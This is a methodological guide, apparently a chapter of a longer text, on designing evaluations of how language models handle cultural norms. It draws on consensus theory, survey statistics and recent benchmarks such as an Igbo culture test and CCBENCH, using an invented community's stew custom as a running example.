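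#### Weighting the votes

The builder can now give more weight to people who know more. On a yes-or-no question, Eda gives the shared answer 95% of the time, so the odds that she is right are 19 to 1. Filip and Goran are each right 75% of the time, so their odds are 3 to 1. If Eda says yes and both men say no, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of yes, a probability of 68%, although a majority vote would have chosen no. If all three say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 171 to 1.

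For a larger group, the builder adds up everyone's weighted votes:

score = Σ ± ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]

The sign is plus for a yes and minus for a no. A positive total means yes is the more likely shared answer, and a total further from zero means more confidence.

#### Checking that there is one shared culture

The method assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that the questions are about equally hard. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that unequal difficulty does little harm. Independence needs more care, because if an interviewer questions a husband and wife together and one prompts the other, both will look more knowledgeable than they are.

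Factor analysis also tests whether people share one set of answers. It separates the agreement between people into patterns, or factors, and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation that factor explains. If people share one culture, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, the rest should be small, and nobody should have a negative score on the first factor.

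Romney and colleagues applied this test to data from a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and 23 had sorted them by whether they needed cold medicines. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. For cold medicines, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. The townspeople had no common answers about which diseases needed cold medicines, although many writers had treated ideas about hot and cold medicine as a shared belief in Latin America. A builder who found the same result and still treated the majority's answer as correct would be inventing a norm.

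A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one because the test combines all the questions. If town and village agree on 39 questions about meals but split on one about the first offer, the first factor will still dominate, and the method will give a single answer to the disputed question. The builder should therefore also check how people divided on each question.

#### How few people are enough

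Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the calculation. Competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the recovered answer key was right on 39 questions. It was wrong on a false statement about which actor played Spartacus, because most students believed it. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the key was still right on 37 questions.

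Romney and colleagues also calculated how many people a true-or-false survey needs. If average competence is 0.7, nine people give at least a 95% chance of settling each question correctly with 99% confidence. At a competence of 0.5, this takes 23 people. The paper's strictest standard, a 99% chance of settling each question with 99.9% confidence, takes 12 people at a competence of 0.8, 16 at 0.7, and well over 30 at 0.5. They call these numbers minimums and a rough guide.

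These small numbers are attractive to a builder with little money, but they apply only if the three assumptions hold. They also rest on tests in which a person who disagreed with the answer key was usually wrong. Members of a family that always accepts the first offer of food are not wrong about anything, but the method would score them as less competent. Romney and colleagues say the model does not suit personal preferences. It therefore fits a question about perceived norms, such as "Do most people here expect a guest to refuse?", much better than one about what respondents themselves think a guest should do.

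Low scores can also be due to chance. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) notes that estimated competences can vary substantially even among equally knowledgeable people, and provides a test for real differences in competence. A builder should therefore not discard someone's answers just because their score is low. If most low scorers are young or live in the capital, they may share a different custom.

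The method estimates which answer people share, not how many people hold it. Nine people's answers might be enough to establish that refusing is the custom, but not whether 70% or 95% of adults expect it.

### Applying consensus theory to language models

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared people with models using a version of the theory designed for rating scales. The human answers came from the World Values Survey and covered ten countries and 12 subject areas. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered the same questions as "someone from" each country. Each model received the request in six wordings, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

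They then estimated one set of shared answers for a country's people and another for the models, and compared them with two measures:

- **Consensus consistency** is the share of questions on which the two shared answers are the same after rounding. A score of 1 means that they match on every question.
- **Variance difference** is the share of variation that the first factor accounts for among the models, minus the same share among people. A positive number means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

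The researchers split the countries into a more ethnically diverse group (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and a less diverse one (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

| Subject and group | Consensus consistency | Variance difference |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, more diverse | 0.80 | 0.228 |
| Corruption, less diverse | 0.88 | 0.121 |
| Happiness, more diverse | 0.44 | −0.031 |
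| Happiness, less diverse | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| Science, more diverse | 0.36 | 0.202 |
| Science, less diverse | 0.48 | 0.150 |

On corruption, the models usually found the answer that people shared but exaggerated how much people agreed on it. On science, the models agreed strongly with one another on answers that mostly differed from people's. On happiness, their answers matched people's poorly, and in the less diverse countries the models also agreed with one another much less than people did. The failures on science and happiness need different remedies, but an average score would not distinguish between them.

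The individual figures are less solid than this pattern. The "happiness" questions that the paper prints ask how often a household went without food, medicine, income, shelter or safety. The answers are facts about a family, not beliefs that a culture shares, so consensus theory suits them badly. The science questions use a ten-point scale and the corruption questions a four-point one, so an exact match is harder on science. The paper also prints only five questions for each of these subjects, and with so few, the first factor accounts for at least a quarter of the variation even if everyone answers at random.

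Some of the models' extra agreement probably comes from the prompts, which named a country but didn't describe a person, much as in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study of emotions.

All ten countries were already in the World Values Survey, so the study does not show how to evaluate a model for a community without data. Its measures could still be useful for such a community after a builder has collected local answers. For example, they could show that a model's answers correctly describe guests refusing the first offer but wrongly imply that everyone follows the custom.

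### What to do when people disagree

Most benchmarks keep only the majority's answer. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 28% of the papers, these included categories too coarse to capture variation within a group. A builder with local survey data can avoid this problem because the data show who disagreed. Suppose the 200 adults in the invented community are 100 villagers and 100 townspeople, and that 97 villagers and 75 townspeople expect a guest to refuse the first offer.

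| Treatment | What happens to the stew question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | It leaves the test if the builder requires 90% agreement | The test no longer covers customs that people dispute |
| Keep a range | Both refusing and accepting may count as correct | A very wide range lets almost any reply pass |
| Keep the full distribution | The standard records 86% for refusing and 14% for accepting | The builder still has to decide what a good reply is |
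| Model subgroups | Villages have a standard of 97%, the town one of 75% | Each group needs enough respondents |

Dropping disputed items makes the test tidier, and it makes sense when the disagreement comes from a badly worded question. But it also removes the situations in which a user is most likely to need advice, and the remaining items may test little more than ordinary good manners.

A range works well if people roughly agree and differ only in degree, for example over how many minutes late a guest can arrive. It works poorly if people follow two separate customs, as with Havaldar and colleagues' accepted range. In that case, the builder should list the acceptable replies instead.

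The full distribution of answers keeps the most information, and the builder can calculate any of the other standards from it later. The builder can also use it to test how well a model estimates the extent to which people agree. If 86% of adults expect a refusal and the model estimates 60%, its estimate is 26 percentage points too low.

Matching the distribution is a poor goal for advice, however. A model that told a random 14% of guests to accept at once would reproduce the community's views perfectly, but some of those guests would be in villages where almost everyone expects a refusal. A guest asking what to say needs to know what their particular hosts expect.

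Separate standards for town and village would help this user. The gap between the two groups is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 31, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the builder doesn't know which division matters, they can use a mixture model to search for groups with different answer keys, though this takes more respondents than checking a division that interviews have already suggested. A subgroup's standard is only a starting point, because a user who mentions living in the capital may still follow village customs.

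### What a small sample can settle

The simple margin of error becomes unreliable when a sample is small or nearly everyone agrees. The Wilson interval works better in both cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose 43 of 50 people expect the first refusal, so p is 0.86. The terms before the plus-or-minus sign add up to 0.898, and the term after it is 0.104. Dividing both by 1.077 gives 0.834 ± 0.096, so the true share is probably between 74% and 93%.

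| People who expect a refusal | Share in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| 172 of 200 | 86% | 81% to 90% |

Answers from ten people can show that refusing is probably the majority custom, but not whether four people in ten reject it. Answers from fifty are enough to call it a strong norm, and answers from two hundred are enough to test whether a model's estimate is close.

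The builder can turn this into a rule before collecting any answers, which prevents them from changing it later to keep a favourite question. For example, an item could count as a clear norm only if the lower end of its interval is above two thirds. Agreement among nine people out of ten would not meet that rule, but agreement among 43 out of 50 would.

The intervals assume a random sample, so they are too narrow if most respondents came from a few villages or one church. Even with a random sample, about two of the 95% intervals in a 40-item test will miss the true share by chance, so a single surprising result is worth checking before it goes into the standard.

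### How far the model should follow the answers

Even perfect data would not show how a model should behave. A survey can establish that 86% of adults expect a guest to refuse, but whether a model should tell the guest to refuse depends on its obligations to its users and the people around them. The evaluation's builder has to decide what those obligations are, because setting a pass mark requires that decision.

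#### Following the majority

The simplest view is that a model should advise what most people in the community consider right. A guest who asks about a custom usually wants to avoid offending someone, and the majority's custom is the safest guess when the model has no other information about the hosts. Following the majority also gives the community's own standards priority over those of a company abroad. A model that drafts a condolence letter has to use some wording, so it can't avoid having a default.

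The main danger is that a model learns to repeat only the most common answer. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found evidence of this in six small open models. They trained the models further on survey answers from 14 countries, then gave them descriptions of individuals from those countries and had them answer 31 questions as those individuals. They scored alignment by how closely the answers matched those of the real people, and diversity by how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries.

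Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Every model's diversity score fell from at least 17.5 to below 11, while real people scored 37.9. On average, people chose 3.61 different options per question, but the models trained on all 14 countries chose 1.06 to 1.65. Five of those six models also picked the most common human answer more often than people did.

On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8% of people answered "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to an option close to most people's answers. However, "trust somewhat" would have earned a slightly higher alignment score under the study's own partial-credit scoring.

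The researchers warn that minorities may lose most, but their evidence is mixed. For one group of Nigerians, one model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training, but three of the six models improved. All six did worse when the training data left out Americans and Australians. The study used only one training method and no model with more than nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger systems may keep more variety. It still shows that a model can score better while becoming less able to tell people apart. A test that gives points only for the majority's answer would reward such a model.

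#### Describing the norm and leaving the choice

Another view is that a model should explain what people expect and let the user decide. It might tell the guest, "Most families here expect you to refuse twice, though some people in town don't mind if you accept at once." This helps guests whether or not they want to fit in, and it includes the views of the 14%.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman cite research in which users had different expectations about how a model should adapt to their culture. Some people, for example, may want a system to understand their dialect but not to write in it. Zhou and colleagues also point out that one person can take on several cultural roles. A doctor who greets patients formally at a clinic may ignore the same rules at home.

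Describing local opinion instead of giving an instruction also has drawbacks. A guest who has just been served a meal needs something to say and has no time for a summary of what people think. Leaving every choice to the individual is also a cultural position. In a community where people expect an adviser to say what is right, a careful list of options could seem cold or evasive. A description can also mislead as badly as an instruction if the model gets the percentages wrong.

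These problems are smallest when the description reflects how much people disagree. If 97% of villagers expect a refusal, the model can advise one, but if a custom divides people 60 to 40, the user needs to hear about both sides.

#### Setting limits

Some majority views would harm people if a model acted on them. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia report that when the World Values Survey asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. Very few people would want a model to tell a Tajik husband that beating his wife is acceptable because his neighbours tolerate it. On this view, a local majority cannot override human rights.

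The researchers tested whether less Western models cross that limit more often. Five older models answered the survey without being told a country. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. One violation was agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations.

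| Model | Universal Declaration | South-East Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |

The paper concludes that models further from WEIRD values were more likely to violate human rights, but the table only partly supports this. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, did worst under the Universal Declaration but second best under the Arab and African charters. GPT-3.5, the closest to WEIRD values, did worst under the South-East Asian declaration. GPT-4 did best under all four, so the choice of charter matters less for some models than for others.

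Deciding what counts as a violation is also hard. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and agreed on 88%. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting a drug addict as a neighbour violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. The judges matched the final human decision on 91% of the sample, but got about 85% of the disputed cases wrong.

A more basic problem is that one of the violations was a description of an abuse, not an endorsement of it. Two models answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. If a test penalises accurate descriptions of harsh norms, it will favour models that leave them out, and a woman who asks how her in-laws will react to a divorce could get false and dangerous reassurance.

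A workable limit therefore restricts what a model recommends or helps with, but not its descriptions of what people think. The builder should also name the document or principle behind the limit, because the regional charters differ in emphasis. The African charter, for example, gives more weight to group rights.

#### How each position changes the pass mark

Suppose a test for the invented community has 100 items. Nearly everyone agrees on 60, and people are divided between two harmless customs on another 30. The majority's answer to the last 10 would restrict someone's rights, for example by forbidding a new wife to visit her parents without permission.

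Model A always recommends the majority's answer. Model B does so on the 60 agreed items and neutrally describes people's views on the other 40. Model C behaves like Model B, except that on the last 10 items it describes what people expect but also supports the person's right to decide.

| Rule for passing an item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the majority's answer | 100 | 60 | 60 |
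| Recommend the majority's answer, within limits | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Describe any disagreement and leave the choice | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| Describe any disagreement, within limits | 60 | 90 | 100 |

The models' replies are the same in every row, but the ranking reverses. With a pass mark of 80, Model A passes under the first two rules and fails under the others. Readers can learn little from a published score of 90 unless the builder also states the rule behind it.

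For everyday advice, the last rule has the strongest case. Under it, the model gives clear guidance where the community agrees, tells users where people disagree, and avoids helping to enforce harmful customs. The rule also needs the most data, because the builder must know how far people agree and whom a norm harms. If 70% of adults think a new wife needs permission to visit her parents, the builder should find out how many young wives agree. Their answers don't settle where the limit belongs, but a builder who asks only household heads would miss any disagreement among the wives.

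## Writing test items and prompting the model

Once the builder has a standard, they have to turn each survey finding into a test item that a model can answer. The same finding can give very different scores depending on how the builder asks, and some of that difference is unrelated to culture.

### One finding as four kinds of item

In the invented community, 172 of 200 adults expect a guest to refuse the first offer of food, and 181 would find a third refusal cold. A multiple-choice item could name the community and ask what most people there expect a hungry guest to say when a friend's mother first offers stew:

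- A. "Yes, please. It smells wonderful."
- B. "Just a small plate, thank you."
- C. "No, thank you. I don't want any."
- D. "I have just eaten, thank you."

Option D is correct because it is a refusal that leaves room for another offer. The question has to include the words "most people" because 28 of the adults did not expect a refusal.

An open question has no answer choices: "In this community, what does a hungry guest say to the first offer of food, and why?" A request for advice is written as a message from a user with a problem: "I'm at my friend's house in the highlands, her mother has just offered me stew and I'm starving. What do I say?"

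In a long conversation, nobody names the community. The user first asks about a word in the local language, mentions a highland market and complains about a cousin who took food at the first offer, then later writes, "I'm having dinner with my boyfriend's parents tonight and I skipped lunch. Any tips?"

| Item | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model prefers the custom to particular mistakes | Whether it would think of the custom unaided |
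| Open question | Whether it can state and explain the custom | Whether it would use the custom to help someone |
| Request for advice | Whether its advice fits the custom | Whether a failure comes from ignorance or from not applying what it knows |
| Long conversation | Whether it picks up clues and adapts to this user | Whether it missed the clues, lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it |

Using all four for the same finding helps locate a failure. If a model explains the custom correctly but tells the hungry guest to accept at once, the failure is in applying the custom.

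*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) calls direct questions "diagnostic" and realistic requests "naturalistic", and recommends using both. It also suggests questions that have no single answer, such as whether it is polite to finish all the food on your plate. A builder could send the stew message with no clue to where the user is. A good reply would then ask where they are, or mention that customs differ.

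### How much the format changes the score

*CultureForest* (2026) used three formats to test models on 5,378 questions about customs in 53 countries and regions. In the easiest, the model picked one of several options. In the second, it judged each option separately as appropriate or not, and had to get all of them right. In the hardest, it wrote its own answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% to 96% on multiple choice but only 51% to 53% when they judged the options separately.

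Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring. A model that judged each of four options correctly 85% of the time would get all four right on about 52% of questions. The same models scored 51 to 57 on the open answers, on a scale from −100 to 100, so these scores are not comparable with the percentages.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using 9,261 situations from 75 countries. Three small and medium-sized models either chose between two actions or gave open-ended advice. When the prompt named the country, the models chose the documented custom 76% to 87% of the time, but only 58% to 75% of their advice fully matched it. The gap was 13 to 21 points, though the model judges that graded the advice were somewhat stricter than people.

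A builder should also run every item without naming the culture. In the same study, models without that information still chose the documented custom 70% to 78% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Presumably, many of the customs were ordinary good manners, or the wrong option would look wrong in any culture. A score of 80% on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a model's knowledge of a particular country.

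An item also must not state the custom. When the prompt gave both the country and the true norm, 93% to 96% of the free-form advice matched that norm. When the prompt gave a false norm instead, only 16% to 43% matched the true one, and the models often abandoned answers they had got right when given only the country. A builder can test for this deliberately by having a user suggest a false custom: "I've heard guests here should accept straight away. Is that right?" A model that agrees would mislead a visitor who had read a bad travel guide.

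However, forced choices don't always make a model look better. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of cultural values with conflicting findings on whether forced choices make cultural differences appear larger or smaller. Reporting results for each format separately is safest.

### The Igbo benchmark

Uzor and colleagues used the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form in their October 2026 benchmark of Igbo culture. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The 296 questions, each available in both English and Igbo, cover food (73), festivals and religion (67), family (58), proverbs (38), social customs (35) and funerals (25). Most of the questions therefore test cultural knowledge and its meaning rather than how to behave with other people.

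The benchmark draws on two states. Imo is the reference point for standard Igbo and appears often in digital text, while Ebonyi has a less documented dialect. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, and the team labelled every wrong option with the misunderstanding it represents:

- **Western default** (292 options): it assumes Western ideas such as individualism or the nuclear family.
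- **Shallow description** (256): it recognises the surface of a custom but not its meaning.
- **Ethnolinguistic substitution** (174): it puts a Yoruba or Hausa custom in place of the Igbo one.
- **Pan-African generalisation** (166): it applies a broad stereotype about Africa.

Eight models answered in three language conditions. The table gives their multiple-choice accuracy across ordinary and persona prompts combined, and how much accuracy changed when the prompt included a persona.

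| Model | All in English | Igbo question, English instructions | All in Igbo | Change with a persona (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | +1.6 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 90.7% | 74.4% | −5.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.1% | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.7% | 86.6% | +0.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 53.7% | 64.8% | +0.2 |
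| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 60.0% | 51.5% | +10.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 12.9% | 28.7% | −8.5 |

GPT-OSS 20B scored so low mainly because it returned no answer to 60% of the questions. It was right on 97% of the questions it did answer.

LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 99.0% in English but 46.1% when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 1.1 points. LLaMA still scored 91.6% when only the question was in Igbo, so it could evidently read most of the questions. A linguist later found minor problems with the phrasing of the Igbo instructions, which may have contributed to the drop. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model lost cultural knowledge when the language changed.

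#### Personas and regions

The personas were a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widowed woman and a professor, each from Imo or Ebonyi. They raised some models' scores and lowered others'. LLaMA 3.1 8B gained at least 8 points with every persona, including the teenage boy. Naming a persona gives the model no information about Igbo funerals, so these gains suggest that the longer prompt made it answer more carefully.

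Accuracy differed by only 0.1 to 0.6 points between the Imo and Ebonyi personas. This doesn't show whether the models can distinguish between the two states, because every question had the same right answer for both. The team had instructed writers to avoid regional variation that would make several answers valid. Testing regional knowledge requires some items whose answers change with the region, such as questions about a custom that villagers keep but townspeople have dropped.

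#### Open answers

A native-speaking linguist graded 1,415 open answers to 59 of the questions. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87.0% of these questions across the three language conditions, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option for 97.2%, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. No other model exceeded 4.5% on explanations.

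The linguist scored each answer from 0 to 2 on factual accuracy, cultural depth, language quality and suitability for the context. Gemini averaged 4.3 out of 8, and the next best model averaged 3.1. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.0 for language but 0.06 for accuracy, so its answers were fluent in both Igbo and English but almost entirely wrong. For most models, accuracy was just as poor in English as in Igbo, but Gemini's rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo.

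The gap between the two formats is probably exaggerated. Only one person graded the answers, and they were told to give the lower score when unsure. Accuracy and depth received the same score on every answer, so the total counts one quality twice. At least one of the printed questions asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death, which makes little sense without options to choose from. Arif and colleagues found a much smaller gap of 13 to 21 points, although their questions were about everyday behaviour and needed less specialised knowledge.

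Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' answers. Its scores closely agreed with the linguist's on language quality, but its average accuracy score was 0.57, compared with the linguist's 0.05. A builder who relied on these scores would have greatly overestimated the models' knowledge.

#### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and several were small even then. Newer ones handle Igbo much better. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked models 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics. GPT-5.6 got 28% right in English and 31% in Igbo, Claude Opus 5 got 28% and 25%, and Grok 4.6 got 29% and 25%. With 100 questions, differences this small could be chance. In *AfrIFact* (2026), which had models check claims from cultural news, GPT-5.2 still scored lower in Igbo (84 to 87 out of 100) than in English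 (98 to 99).

Despite the low scores on statistics, new models may know a lot about African culture. The best model in Afolabi and colleagues' study correctly answered 96% of the English questions about culture in 54 African countries. But neither study asked models to explain the meaning of an Igbo custom, the task on which the older models did worst.

### Writing better wrong options

Seven of the eight models, including two with only eight billion parameters, scored at least 96% on the Igbo questions in English but could rarely explain the answers. The most likely explanation is that they could reject the wrong options without knowing the custom.

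One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. Its Western option is to split everything "strictly" into equal personal shares, regardless of each relative's rank, for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Even someone who doesn't know the proverb can see that this is unlikely to be village wisdom. The labels also provide little information about a model's errors, because a model that scores 96% gets only about 12 of 296 questions wrong.

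Before the full evaluation, a builder can check whether the test items give away their answers. A model given only the four options, without the question, should choose correctly about a quarter of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the wording of the options is revealing the answer. The builder can also give the full test to a few dozen people from outside the community and rewrite any item that most of them get right.

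Plausible wrong options can come from a neighbouring people's customs, customs the community has abandoned, or models' own mistakes. *MSQA* (2026) sorted models' wrong answers to questions written in many languages and found that 47% misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, and another 19% involved a local term or idiom. A builder could collect models' free-form answers to the stew question, ask culture representatives which ones are wrong, and use those as the wrong options.

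*CultureForest* bases each question on three norms, and each option follows a different combination of them. In the stew question, C follows the rule about refusing but breaks the one about leaving room for another offer. A model that has learned only "refuse food here" can't distinguish C from D. All the options should be similar in length and tone, with no telltale words such as "strictly" or "absolute".

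### CCBENCH and culture that nobody names

Varadarajan and colleagues built CCBENCH to test whether models pick up norms that users only imply. They took health-related norms from cultural profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese people, and linked each norm to one or more values. For example, they linked the values of politeness and respect for authority to an Afghan patient's reluctance to ask questions.

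The researchers then created ten simulated users per culture and randomly set each user to accept or reject each value. A user who accepted both values in the example would follow the norm, and one who rejected both would avoid it. If a user's positions on the two values cancelled out, the user was neutral and the norm didn't count towards the score. This keeps the test from treating everyone in a culture alike, but the random combinations may include some that few real people hold. A builder with survey data can copy combinations from real respondents instead.

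GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier chats for each user, three about health and 15 based on real users' opening questions. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept greetings such as "Namaste" and mentions of halal food. Each user then asked the 52 health questions. A checklist described how a reply should accommodate each norm the user followed or avoided.

The table shows how often models accommodated norms that users wanted to follow.

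| Model | Question only | With earlier chats | Chats, and told to look for cultural clues | Norms stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.9% |

The paper's text lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models, but its results table lists DeepSeek-R1 instead. Qwen's figures are unreliable because, when given extra context, the model often produced long reasoning but no reply.

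Missing the clues explains only part of the models' failure, since scores stayed below 27% even when the prompt stated the norms. Stating the norms also made models worse at leaving out customs that users avoided. DeepSeek-R1's success rate at leaving them out fell from 46.0% with the chats to 27.7% with the stated norms, perhaps because naming a custom leads a model to bring it up.

The checklists may also set too high a standard. The average user followed or avoided between 7 and 16 norms, depending on the culture, and the researchers chose health questions that GPT-5.2 had judged relevant to over 90% of the norms. A reply about a rash might therefore need to reflect a dozen preferences, which even a thoughtful local doctor might not attempt. A builder should have community members answer some of the questions to find out what score a good reply gets. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and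 graded the replies, so the scores could favour its own answers.

For the stew item, a simpler design would give each user one or two relevant norms and only a few clues. The builder could run the same final message without the chats, with the chats, and with the community named in the prompt. If the model succeeds only when the prompt names the community, it is failing to pick up on the clues.

### Separating language from culture

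A prompt in Igbo about an Igbo custom differs from a prompt in English about an American one in both language and culture. To separate the two effects, Afolabi and colleagues asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each in five languages. The table shows average accuracy across the eight models they tested for two of the languages.

| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
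|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 11% | 28% | 27% |

Each row is one language, and each column is one country. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores on questions about Nigeria by 9 points, but in English, scores were about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other countries. The main problem was therefore missing knowledge. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference.

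The balance may be different for customs. Afolabi and colleagues note that language was the larger obstacle in Afri-MCQA, a set of African cultural questions written by native speakers. But language was not the only obstacle, since models also struggled with the questions in English, according to MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*.

A builder can use the same grid for behaviour, with the invented community and a second community in the columns and their two languages in the rows. Eriksson and colleagues used a grid of four societies and four languages in their study of everyday norms. They had found larger differences between societies when prompting in local languages, and needed to know whether those differences reflected the societies or only the languages.

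Using a community's language is a poor substitute for stating the community in the prompt, because language doesn't affect all models in the same way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared stating a user's country in English with stating it in the local language. The local language moved Claude's advice towards collectivist values but seemed to move Gemini's towards personal autonomy. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that prompting in Chinese instead of English did not reliably produce the patterns seen in Chinese people.

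The instructions and the item can also be in different languages, as in the Igbo benchmark. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) varied the language of each separately, using Arabic and English, to test a system called JEV. Without a persona, JEV answered more like its American personas than its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language. The exception used Arabic and asked about an unnamed third person, so a small change in framing can affect which culture appears to be the default.

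A builder should also run each item with and without a persona prompt, because the persona's effect varies by model and country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), telling GPT-5 to answer as a member of a given culture brought its answers 14% closer to the human scores across six countries, but the same instruction moved Llama 3.1's answers 38% further away. Averaged across models, the instruction improved the match for India and Japan but worsened it for France and Iran. The persona should leave out details such as education or age unless the survey shows that they change the answer.

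### Shuffled options and repeated answers

Some models tend to pick an option because of its position. When Uzor and colleagues shuffled the options, accuracy fell significantly for four of the eight models. They tried only two of the 24 possible orders for four options. An evaluation can use four orders that put the right answer in each position once, which takes fewer runs than using all 24.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that averaging over the orders can hide the position bias it is meant to correct. If a model always picks the first of two options, its average over both orders suggests that it has no preference between them, when in fact its choice depends only on position. The builder should therefore also report how often the model chose the same content in every order.

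Models can give different answers to an identical prompt as well, so the builder needs to repeat each item. Repetition has limits, though. If n is the number of items and k the number of answers to each, the margin of error for the average score is about:

1.96 × √(B/n + W/(nk))

B measures how much the model's success rate varies between items, and W measures how much its answers vary within an item. If a model gives suitable advice 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half, B is 0.04 and W is 0.17.

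| Items | Answers to each | Total answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 14 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 7 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 6 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 4 points |

It is worth collecting ten answers to each item, but increasing that to a hundred adds little. Adding items helps more, if the builder has enough survey findings to write them. The formula assumes that the items are independent, so ten versions of the stew message provide less information than items about ten different customs.

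### Masking names and other surface clues

A reply can look culturally informed because it repeats a local name or dish. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much such clues contribute. Twelve models wrote stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. The researchers extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as foods, festivals, places and personal names, and trained software to guess which language each marker came from.

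The software was right 99.1% of the time with the original markers, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after the researchers also replaced names with a neutral word. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Much of the apparent cultural difference therefore came from wording and names, but some remained after these changes.

Masking can also remove real cultural content, since a place name or a festival may be what makes a story local. The study covered only three widely used languages, and markers appeared in 6.6% of the stories and news items. Its results show that builders need this control, but not how large the effect would be for Igbo or Akan.

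Removing names may not be enough in some languages. When Feng and colleagues deleted names and words such as "he" and "girl", software became much less accurate at identifying the main character's gender in English and Chinese. The deletions made little difference in French, where grammar also marks gender. In a language with separate formal and informal words for "you", the grammar of a message could reveal who is older.

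For the stew item, the builder can write one version with a local name and dish, one with "my friend" and "food", and one with a name from another community. If the advice changes only when the name does, the model is relying on the name. Names are useful clues in real conversations, but relying on them becomes a fault when the model ignores stronger evidence, for example when a user with a local name says the dinner is in another country.

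The names in a test item may matter less than its format. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment on hiring, lending and medical decisions in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect after statistical correction. The choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Builders should therefore test names within each format before attributing a difference to them.

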